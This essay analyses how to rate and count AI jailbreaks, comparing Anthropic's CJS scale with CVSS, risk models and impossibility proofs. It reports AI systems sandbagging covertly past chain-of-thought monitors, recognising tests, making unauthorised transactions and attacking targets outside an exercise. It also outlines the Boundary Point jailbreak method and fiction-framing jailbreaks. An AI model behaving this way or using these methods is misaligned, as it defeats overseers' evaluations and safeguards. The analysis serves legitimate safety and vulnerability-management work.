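Figures about known attacks can also go out of date quickly. CNAS notes that in January 2026 Anthropic reported no universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, after 198,000 attempts with its defensive method in place. In February the UK's AI Security Institute developed a stronger attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The attacker takes a batch of harmful prompts that a model refuses, distorts the text until some get through, and uses the share that gets through as a score. The attacker then gradually removes the distortion, adjusting an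 added piece of attack text to keep the score high, until the undistorted prompts work. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours.

The time or money needed to find a new jailbreak is a better measure of a model's resistance than the block rate for an old one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test in which FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. Such results still depend on who the attacker is. Within a week, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, had co-written an article mentioning a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

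### The CJS scale, step by step

Anthropic outlined its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale on 30 June and published a fuller draft within days. The partners it named were Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose report had started the dispute. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking, and a rater scores each one on four axes:

| Axis | What it covers | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
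| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | 0: no gain over existing tools | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | 0: a single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
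| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | 0: months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain measures how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking ability, while ease of weaponization measures how little skill with AI models the attacker needs to use it. A prompt that anyone can paste in, but that produces only beginners' advice, scores low on capability gain and high on ease. A technique that takes an AI specialist a week of retries but produces a professional exploit scores high on capability gain and low on ease. Unreliable answers reduce the capability gain. If nine out of ten exploits fail and only an expert can identify the one that works, the attacker still needs an expert.

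The rater starts with capability gain. If it is zero, the scoring ends and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, "Informational". Otherwise the rater adds up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level, from CJS-0 for the lowest totals through low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2) and high (CJS-3) to critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each several times as serious as the one below. A critical jailbreak would then be 27 times as serious as a low one if "several" means three, and 125 times if it means five.

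People can raise the provisional level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it because a narrow, unreliable technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, because nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or because it is more dangerous when combined with another known jailbreak. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples, which range from a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (CJS-4) to a harmless, tutorial-style SQL injection exercise (CJS-0).

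Anthropic would probably have rated Amazon's jailbreak CJS-0. If weaker models could do everything in the report, the capability gain was zero, and the raters wouldn't score the other axes. An official who cared more about what else the technique might unlock would have disputed the zero. It is unclear from the draft whether that official could still use the discretion to raise levels after a zero had ended the scoring.

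### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show that capability gain depends on the date. In its hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and gets it to find the flaw in Log4j when no other tool or model can. The capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the gain is zero because every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the level drops to CJS-0.

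The baseline can change within days. An engineer at Alibaba had found Log4Shell by late November 2021, and attacks had begun by 10 December. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw on 1 December would have been extremely valuable to a criminal, but two weeks later it would have revealed only what was in the news.

This is an improvement on CVSS, whose base score for Log4Shell has to stay at 10.0 no matter how many scanners detect the flaw. The new abilities a jailbreak gives an attacker are a large part of what a government needs to know when deciding whether to order a model offline. Removing a model that gives attackers nothing new protects nobody and deprives defenders of a tool.

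But a rating relative to other tools must be dated and updated, and it is hard to use for tracking trends. Suppose a developer records ten CJS-3 jailbreaks one year and two the next. Its safeguards may have improved, or rival models may have caught up, so that jailbreaks once rated CJS-3 are now rated CJS-1. In the second case, the CJS-3 count falls even though attackers have more help available than before.

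The baseline also depends on which tools count as available. Suppose three developers release equally capable models and the same jailbreak works on all of them. Each developer could argue that attackers can get the same help from the other two models, so all three could score the jailbreak zero. The drafters could prevent this by comparing a jailbroken model only with what other models do while their safeguards are working.

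### Adding the scores

Like the older versions of CVSS, CJS adds up ratings that only give an order. Anthropic could reply that adding is appropriate for an exponential scale, because adding on a logarithmic scale is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. Engineers add decibels for this reason when they calculate the combined effect of two amplifiers. If every point on every axis made a jailbreak three times as dangerous, the total would rank jailbreaks correctly.

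Adding the scores only works if a point multiplies the danger by the same factor on each axis. Suppose two jailbreaks have equal scores for breadth and ease. The first scores 4 for capability gain and 0 for discoverability, and the second scores 2 for each. Their totals are equal, so both get the same level. If each point multiplies the danger by three, this is right, since 3⁴ = 3² × 3² = 81. But going from a secret technique to a public one may increase the number of people who have it from a dozen to millions, so a point of discoverability might well multiply the danger by ten. The first jailbreak would then still have a danger of 81, but the second would have 3² × 10² = 900, about eleven times as much.

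A developer also needs to respond differently to the two. It has time for a careful repair when an expert-level technique is known only to one trusted researcher, but it needs to block a public technique of moderate power immediately. Publishing the four scores beside the level would preserve this information, as CVSS does by publishing a flaw's ratings along with its score.

The discoverability axis is also flawed, because a technique scores 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, even if finding it took little skill. A developer could therefore lower a jailbreak's severity rating by persuading the person who found it to keep quiet, which wouldn't stop a criminal from finding it independently. Rescorla's argument about disclosure depended on the probability of such rediscovery. The draft also gives the highest score to techniques so easy to find that they might as well be public.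 Such a technique would qualify for both the highest and the lowest score if its finder kept it secret.

None of the four axes covers whether attackers are already using the jailbreak. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks, so the company clearly considers active use important. Under the draft, raters could account for it only by raising the level at their discretion. CVSS users similarly complained that flaws under attack were hard to tell from the rest. CISA's new patching rule addresses this by making known exploitation one of its four questions.

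### Who does the rating

Anthropic published the draft without a study of whether different people give the same jailbreak the same scores. It could send descriptions of 30 jailbreaks to raters at Amazon, Microsoft, CAISI and a few universities, and ask them to rate some again several months later, as Wunder and colleagues did with CVSS. Raters would probably disagree most about capability gain, because they would need to know what every widely available tool can do. Testing the scores against outcomes would be much harder, because it requires a record of which jailbreaks attackers used and how much harm resulted.

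Rating severity also gives developers a conflict of interest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that companies have a reason to understate severity because they like to boast that their models withstood outside testing. The usual rubrics are secret and differ between companies, so a finding that one company rates as most severe might hardly interest another. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers and reports that the developers listen but dispute severity and set their own timetables for repairs.

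The rule that judgment can only raise a level does little to prevent understatement, because the developer also chooses the scores that set the minimum level. A developer that wants a low level can give a low score for capability gain, and a zero is enough to settle the level.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS, partly because it is public. They also want an independent expert to hear appeals, and published statistics on how often a developer's leaders overrule that expert. In the longer term, they want a clearing house, modelled on CERT/CC, that would receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer. Anthropic already meets some of their demands in how it handles hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also report it to other companies, and can publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, so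 a researcher who disagrees with a rating can say so in public. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

CNAS proposes that the government do the rating. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and assess its universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks and diffusion roughly correspond to capability gain and discoverability in CJS. Depth, which has no close counterpart in CJS, is whether the jailbreak works only for a single answer, throughout a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task by itself. The government's response would depend on the assessment and could range from a patch to cutting off public access. Having the government rate jailbreaks would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but the government was itself a party to the dispute in June.

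Resilient Cyber's main objection is that CJS ignores where the model is running. The same jailbreak is more serious in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. The omission matters to companies that deploy models, because they will have to adjust the ratings themselves. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, as happened with CVSS. The omission matters less for Anthropic's purpose. Someone who uses Fable 5 to attack a hospital can bring their own tools, so the danger depends little on what a particular customer has connected to the model.

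### The case for a rough scale

Anthropic concedes that any method of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect, but sees value in a common way to communicate approximate severity. The June dispute supports the case for a common method. Anthropic and the administration spent two weeks arguing in untestable terms such as "narrow" and "national security threat". If they had agreed on the CJS axes beforehand, they could have asked whether existing tools could do what the jailbroken model did, and how many other targets the technique worked on. CAISI could have investigated both questions within days.

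Most of this benefit comes from the four questions and would remain if nobody added up the answers. The total becomes useful when a developer has hundreds of reports to sort, and even then a rough order would be enough. Tying a legal consequence to a level, as the payment card industry did with a CVSS score of 4.0, would be much riskier, because one disputed point could then take a model offline. Anthropic says it will use the scale to calibrate its own response, but it has specified a response only for the most severe class. For that class, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

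The draft leaves room for judgment, which is also a strength at this stage, because new kinds of jailbreak will appear that the axes don't capture and a rigid formula would misrate them. If raters record each time they raise a level and why, the drafters will learn where the scores go wrong.

Anthropic still describes CJS as an early draft. The main development since July came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria sound like three of the four CJS axes, but the similarity doesn't prove that one system grew out of the other. The Forum's backing could give a scale wider reach, since its members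 include OpenAI, which was not among the partners Anthropic named in June. The proposed system won't be a standard in use until developers publish ratings of real jailbreaks.

### Scores for AI systems and models of an attack

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has been developing a broader system, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It had reached version 0.8 by the summer of 2026, according to Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project. AIVSS covers jailbreaks, data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from), misaligned agents and other weaknesses, with an initial focus on AI agents. Like CVSS, it produces a numerical score and has an online calculator, but it also incorporates SSVC's decision trees. Its founding members include people from NIST, the National Security Agency, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, so no single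 developer controls it. Resilient Cyber favors moving the work on jailbreak severity to this project or a similar body.

AIVSS is harder to validate because it covers many kinds of weakness. A rater study would have to include poisoned data and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks, since raters who agree about one kind might not agree about the others.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes another score inspired by CVSS. One of its dimensions is "blast radius", the number of models and vendors that a technique affects. In CJS, by contrast, a jailbreak gets no extra points for working on every company's model, and could even lose points if raters count the other jailbroken models as tools already available.

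A risk model would replace the score with estimates of probability. The analyst breaks an attack into steps, estimates the chance of success at each one given that the earlier steps succeeded, and multiplies. Suppose an attacker must find an unknown flaw, write an exploit for it, and then get in without being noticed:

| Invented case | Finds a flaw | Writes an exploit | Gets in unnoticed | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
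|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 2% | 20% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Jailbreak makes finding flaws five times as likely | 10% | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Jailbreak doubles the chance at every step | 4% | 40% | 20% | 3.2 |

A jailbreak that helps a little with every step of an attack is more dangerous than one that helps a lot with a single step. Anthropic makes the related point that a broader technique is more likely to cover all the steps an attack requires. In the risk model, the value of breadth follows from the structure of the attack, so nobody has to decide how many points to give it.

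Real attacks also have alternative routes, which turn the chain of steps into a network. If attackers can steal a password instead of exploiting a flaw, a jailbreak that only finds flaws adds less to the total risk. The analyst multiplies the chance of success by the number of attempts and the average damage to get an expected loss. A jailbreak known to ten attackers instead of 1,000 affects a hundredth as many attempts. When public tools improve, the analyst raises the baseline percentages in the first row, and the difference between the rows shrinks.

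For new kinds of attack, most of the inputs are guesses, so the results are less precise than they look. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, an analyst who overestimates each of the three by a factor of two gets a result eight times too high. Still, people who disagree can find the step where their estimates differ and test it, for instance by measuring how often the jailbroken model writes a working exploit. They can also compare the predicted number of attacks with the number investigators later record, which isn't possible with a total of CJS points.

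## Conceptual arguments: whether AI flaws can be listed and counted

A team that rates a jailbreak's severity has already decided that it is a single new jailbreak, rather than a variant of an earlier one or several different ones. CVE has written rules for making this decision about software flaws. Whether similar rules could work for AI models depends on how closely the models' failures resemble software flaws.

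### The case for one system

Spring and colleagues, all from the institute that houses CERT/CC, asked in 2020 what would happen if flaws in AI systems received CVE identifiers. Their main example was a weakness in classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as types of road sign. An attacker can craft inputs that make a classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method, give whatever wrong answer the attacker wants.

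This weakness deserved a CVE entry by the letter of the rules. CVE has no strict definition of a vulnerability, but its rules favour listing anything that violates a product's security policy. Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable error rate could be such a policy. Suppose a company promises that its face scanner will admit no more than one stranger in 100,000. Patterned glasses that get strangers in half the time would violate that policy, even if every line of the scanner's code is correct. An entry can also cover a method that nobody knows how to use securely, and MD5, a formula for computing digital fingerprints of files, has one. The list may already include an AI flaw, since Apple fixed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Face ID, by "improving Face ID machine learning models".

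In the exercise, the classifier weakness scored 10.0 under CVSS, because a reasonable worst case for such a general method includes a car crash. Spring and colleagues suspected that the score reflected a problem with CVSS. Several CERT/CC analysts thought the weakness belonged in Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of mistake, because nobody knew how to fix it and many organisations require their staff to fix every CVE promptly. The paper does not recommend either course.

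*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case for the analogy. It argues that testing AI systems is a branch of cyber security, because attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the model or the software around it. It also points out that cyber security has its own unpatchable flaws. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors with no general fix, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks is insecure by design but too entrenched to replace. The industry patches particular exploits where it can, makes attacks harder, and adds layers of defence so that one failure doesn't compromise the whole system. AI developers do much the same with jailbreaks. The paper proposes recording each unpatchable type of attack as a class, like a CWE entry, and each specific implementation as a separate vulnerability, like a CVE.

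Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024) disagree in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*. They argue that CVE and CWE suit static flaws in code, and that AI needs its own database, catalogue of weaknesses and severity score. But a separate database would also need a rule for what counts as one entry.

### One jailbreak or a thousand

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to steal a car, but answers if the user says the explanation is for a novel, a film script, or a stage play in Portuguese. A tester could record this as one flaw (fiction), three flaws (novels, films and plays), or thousands (one for each wording that works).

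Software databases have the same problem, which Christey and Martin called abstraction bias. CVE's main rule is to count two flaws separately if developers can fix them independently. Two browsers with the same type of mistake get separate entries because each needs its own patch, while several versions of one browser can share an entry.

A tester could apply this rule to the car thief's novel by blocking that request and then trying the film script. If the film script no longer works either, the two prompts exploit one flaw. The rule works fairly well when the repair is a filter, because engineers can switch a filter on and off and see which prompts it stops. It works less well when the repair is retraining, because the number of flaws would depend on which training examples the developer chose. Training on a few refusals about novels might leave the film script working, while training on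 varied examples might stop both. Programmers sometimes have a similar choice between fixing nine programs separately and repairing a function that all nine use, but they can see in the code what the programs share.

Anyone listing a flaw also has to decide which product has it. Researchers designed a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two popular programs that detect people in images. Spring and colleagues considered listing such a flaw once for the training method or separately for each trained model. An entry for the method might stay open for decades. Entries for individual models would allow more specific advice, such as using infrared cameras, which a printed pattern is less likely to fool. But every released model would then have open entries, because at the time an attacker who knew a model's defences could get past them.

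Companies also adapt models for their own use. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop with experts from industry, universities and government, warns that attacks and repairs may not transfer between versions of a model adapted locally on different devices. A tester would have to check each version before recording a flaw in a single entry for all of them.

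People can still list jailbreaks, and a list of classes, such as "requests disguised as fiction", would help developers compare findings. But a total is hard to interpret unless the list's editors publish their counting rule.

### Failure as a rate

A server running the vulnerable version of Log4j carried out an attacker's command whenever the right text reached its log. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an attacker's prompt may fail 99 times and work on the hundredth. Asking whether a model has a flaw therefore means asking how often attacks succeed, with which prompts and over how many tries.

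It may even be unclear which inputs are attacks. Musser and colleagues mention people who wear sunglasses, which make it harder for a facial recognition system to identify them, whether they are fugitives or have sensitive eyes.

Chance plays a part in some software flaws too. In a race condition, an attack works only if two events happen in the right order, perhaps within microseconds, so the attacker keeps trying until it works. CVE lists such flaws without difficulty. An error-rate policy would extend this to AI by counting a flaw as present if the failure rate under stated conditions exceeds a limit. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) recommend a similar policy for rules about what a model may output, setting a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated adversary.

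The adversary matters because attackers don't pick prompts at random. A model might fail on one in a million ordinary requests but on half of the requests that an attacker has worked on for a week. A policy that covers only ordinary requests would not account for the higher failure rate.

To show with the usual 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below a limit of 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 independent tries without a failure. Any such limit is also arbitrary, since a model that fails 0.11% of the time would have the flaw and one that fails 0.09% of the time would not. Developers should therefore publish the failure rate beside any count of flaws.

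### Repairing a model

The volunteers who maintain Log4j could fix Log4Shell by changing the code that carried out the lookup commands. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training adjusts together, and engineers usually can't identify which ones cause a particular jailbreak. According to Musser and colleagues, repairing a model may require expensive retraining, may make it worse at handling harmless inputs, or may not be feasible.

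Their report includes no measured case of a repair that caused new failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has some indirect evidence. Astra is a new model rather than a patched version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so nobody can trace their differences to one repair, but the changes were mixed. Astra received fewer flags for misbehaviour overall but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords and keys. Its chain of thought was less informative to monitors than Sol's. It also refused so many questions in some biology tests that OpenAI attributes most of the jump in certain adjusted scores to safety training rather than greater ability.

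Software patches can also break things, and AI developers have quicker repairs that leave the model unchanged, such as filters and written instructions. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. When testers gave it a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 7.4%.

Fazelnia and colleagues describe repairs that are even more like ordinary software fixes. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses the detailed probabilities a model attaches to its answers to work out whether someone's record was in the training data. Developers can defend against this without retraining the model, either by rounding the probabilities or by showing only those for the most likely answers.

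In cyber security terms, most of these repairs are mitigations rather than patches, because the weakness remains and a different prompt may exploit it. Musser and colleagues expect AI developers to rely more on mitigation and to be more willing to leave systems online with known vulnerabilities. "Fixed" could therefore mean several things in a developer's record of jailbreaks. A useful entry would state whether the developer retrained the model or added a filter, how often the original prompt and close variants still work, and whether any other behaviour worsened.

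### Abilities that nobody wants to remove

Some of the most serious dangers come from a model being good at what it was built to do. OpenAI defines its Critical threshold for cybersecurity by what a model can do, without mentioning any defect. Some legitimate users want such abilities, including the Project Glasswing partners who use Mythos to find and repair flaws.

A model's measured ability also depends on elicitation. The same model that fails at a hacking task in ten minutes may succeed with ten hours, better instructions and a program for examining other programs. OpenAI therefore describes its capability scores as a lower bound, and says that further training, longer runs or different supporting software could bring out more ability.

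The way OpenAI scores refusals and partial answers can determine whether a model reaches a warning level. One of Astra's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that someone making a biological weapon would need. Astra answered 38 correctly (63.33%), which is below OpenAI's warning level of 80%, but it refused or only partially answered 16 others. If OpenAI counts those 16 as correct, the score rises to 54 (90.00%). Astra's real ability probably lies between these figures, and it would reach the warning level if it could have answered ten of the 16 correctly. OpenAI cautiously treats the model as above the level.

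Changing only the instructions can also change a score. OpenAI tested Astra and Sol on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and then asked them to underperform. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%.

By definition, a vulnerability lets someone violate a security policy. Network scanners are useful tools, and nobody lists them as vulnerabilities just because criminals also use them to look for ways in. A jailbreak of Mythos fits the definition, so it belongs on a list of flaws. Mythos's hacking ability helps determine how severe the jailbreak is, and the CJS scale likewise uses capability gain to help determine severity.

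This reply works well for misuse by outsiders. It still allows a flaw to become more severe when somebody writes better software for running the model, even if the model and the jailbreak stay the same. Fazelnia and colleagues propose reassessing severity whenever an AI system's behaviour shifts, and it should also be reassessed when the tools around the system improve. The definition fits less well when a model causes harm without anyone getting past a safeguard. Sinha and colleagues compare misaligned models to insider threats, such as a dishonest employee. Employers try to limit what such a person can do without expecting to list every way an employee might misbehave.

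### Models that recognise tests

Log4j handled a lookup command the same way whether a criminal or a company's own scanner sent it, but a language model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

Apollo Research ran Astra in six test environments for OpenAI. Astra's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. In OpenAI's simulation of tasks that its staff had given to Codex, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%. The figure for the original conversations was 0.76%.

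Anthropic's figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2 covers only transcripts in which recognising a test seemed to affect the model's choice. Apollo also counted cases where a model merely mentioned that it might be in a test, so the two companies' figures aren't comparable.

OpenAI tried to find out how much awareness of being tested affected the results. In 54,218 simulated tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. If the flags are independent, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, the reduction was about 57%. Astra's improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from tasks where it voiced suspicion. The check can't rule out suspicions that Astra never wrote down, and its chain of thought is sometimes very short or empty.

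Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and sometimes spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it had concluded that the targets were fake, the test exaggerates the danger. The institute doesn't yet know how far this influenced the results.

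Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, would be harder to correct for. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and hide it, a monitor that read the chain of thought detected this on fewer than 11% of the affected questions about dangerous knowledge. For Sol, it detected this on nearly all such questions. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it sandbagged covertly. OpenAI had asked for the behaviour, so the experiment measures only Astra's ability to hide underperformance. Transformer reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is very worried that Astra already sandbags on safety tasks it dislikes, though this is only a suspicion.

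Ordinary software can also cheat on tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. For AI models, the nearest equivalent to road testing is replaying real work. In the Codex simulation, a judge saw Astra's simulated version of a task beside the original and mistook the simulation for the real one 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart.

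Investigators could find Volkswagen's test detection in the software because the company's engineers had written it there. Nobody wrote Astra's ability to recognise tests, so outsiders have to infer it from what the model does and writes. Cyber security has a weaker answer to this objection than to any other, because vulnerability counts, CVSS and EPSS all rest on the assumption that a product doesn't adjust its behaviour to the person examining it.

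### Was software ever a fixed list?

Several of these objections assume that a program contains a definite set of flaws. Spring and colleagues repeat an argument by their co-author Allen Householder that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities until somebody invented the aeroplane. Similarly, stickers on stop signs became a vulnerability for image classifiers only when companies started putting classifiers in self-driving cars. New attack methods also create vulnerabilities. Processors that had worked for years turned out to be vulnerable when researchers discovered Spectre, although nobody had altered the chips.

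As the argument holds, a count of flaws depends on what attackers know and where people use a product, but this doesn't make software and AI models equally open-ended. The OpenBSD study found that discoveries of old flaws slowed over several years, which suggests that the code contained a limited number of flaws that the attack methods of the time could exploit.

Developers could test whether the discovery of flaws in an AI model slows over time, as it did in OpenBSD. They would keep one model unchanged, give red teams the same number of hours each month, and count the jailbreaks that need separate fixes. If discoveries slowed, developers could treat the model's flaws as limited for planning purposes. But the test might end too soon, because the slowdown in OpenBSD took years to appear and the leading AI developers usually replace their models within months.

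### What Vassilev's proof shows

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) builds on Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

The proof concerns a checker, a program that verifies proofs and never accepts a false statement. The statements in question have the form "no program of a million bits or fewer prints this prompt". Many of them are true, because there are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs that short, and each program prints at most one prompt.

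Suppose a search program goes through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof. When the checker accepts a proof that no program of a million bits or fewer can print some prompt, the search program prints that prompt and stops. The search program needs only about 20 bits to store the number one million, and the rest of its code has a fixed length of perhaps a few thousand bits. If the checker ever accepted such a proof, a program far shorter than a million bits would print a prompt that no program of that length can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never accept such a proof, even though many statements of this kind are true.

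The proof shows that a checker can't verify certain truths about the length of the programs that print a prompt. This doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, because a guardrail can decide whether to block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. The proof even takes its prompts from the set that the policy blocks. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would be useless, but no adversarial prompt would get past it, and Vassilev's theorem would still be true.

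Vassilev also extends the theorem to real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. That limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle. Vassilev is right that nobody has the resources to go through them all, but that is a practical obstacle and doesn't follow from Gödel.

Amer and colleagues call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that if a model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists only when some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the policy. An algorithm can do this for a ban on certain phrases, but not for a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) gives the example of the plan "Solve this puzzle, then open the safe", which is safe exactly when the puzzle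 has no solution. To judge all such plans correctly, a guard would have to determine whether each puzzle has a solution. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no finite blacklist can block every dangerous program when danger is defined by what programs do.

These results do not establish how often a guard makes mistakes. Amer and colleagues show that an imperfect guard must make mistakes on infinitely many texts, but these texts could be so rare that nobody ever encounters one. If outputs have a maximum length, an exact guard exists, although no general method can construct it for every length. A time limit on plans also makes checking possible, but *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* shows that checking some plans would take nearly all the time allowed. Exact control is easier when the danger is a specific action. A monitor that can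 observe and stop everything an agent does can block every bank transfer without predicting which texts will lead to one.

Similar limits apply to ordinary software. As Amer and colleagues note, Fred Cohen showed long ago that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a virus. Antivirus products are still useful, so lacking a perfect defense doesn't make AI models different from the software that security teams already protect.

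Vassilev's practical advice is sound with or without the proof. Vassilev recommends that red teams keep looking for new adversarial prompts, that guardrails be updated frequently, and that defenders prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly after an attack, so that new exploits require more resources than attackers have. Vassilev also notes that the proof does not show attackers how to construct an exploit, and that adding rules against known prompts still makes attacks harder.

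### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from cyber security | Does it carry over to AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Counts rise when people search harder | Yes | More red teaming and monitoring also find more jailbreaks and incidents |
| The total depends on what counts as one flaw | In altered form | Asking whether two flaws need separate repairs works for filters, but after retraining the answer depends on how the developer retrained |
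| A vulnerable version has the flaw until someone patches it | In altered form | A model fails at some rate, so a record needs the rate, the conditions and a limit |
| A patch removes the flaw | Mostly fails | Filters and instructions leave the weakness in place, and retraining can change other behaviour |
| Fixing flaws gradually uses up the supply | Not established | Developers replace models too quickly for a long record, and new prompts are easy to invent |
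| Severity differs from risk | Yes | Harm also depends on who uses a jailbreak, how often and against whom |
| Adding up ranked ratings can mislead | Yes | The arithmetic has the same problem whatever the ratings describe |
| Different raters may score the same flaw differently | Yes | People still have to judge capability gain and breadth |
| A flaw's base severity stays the same while the product does | Fails | Better tools and longer runs can increase what an unchanged model can do |
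| Researchers should check scores against recorded attacks | In altered form | Developers can measure rule-breaking in real use, but records of the resulting harm are scarce |
| A product behaves the same in a test as in use | Fails | Models can recognise tests, and this may make their behaviour better or worse |
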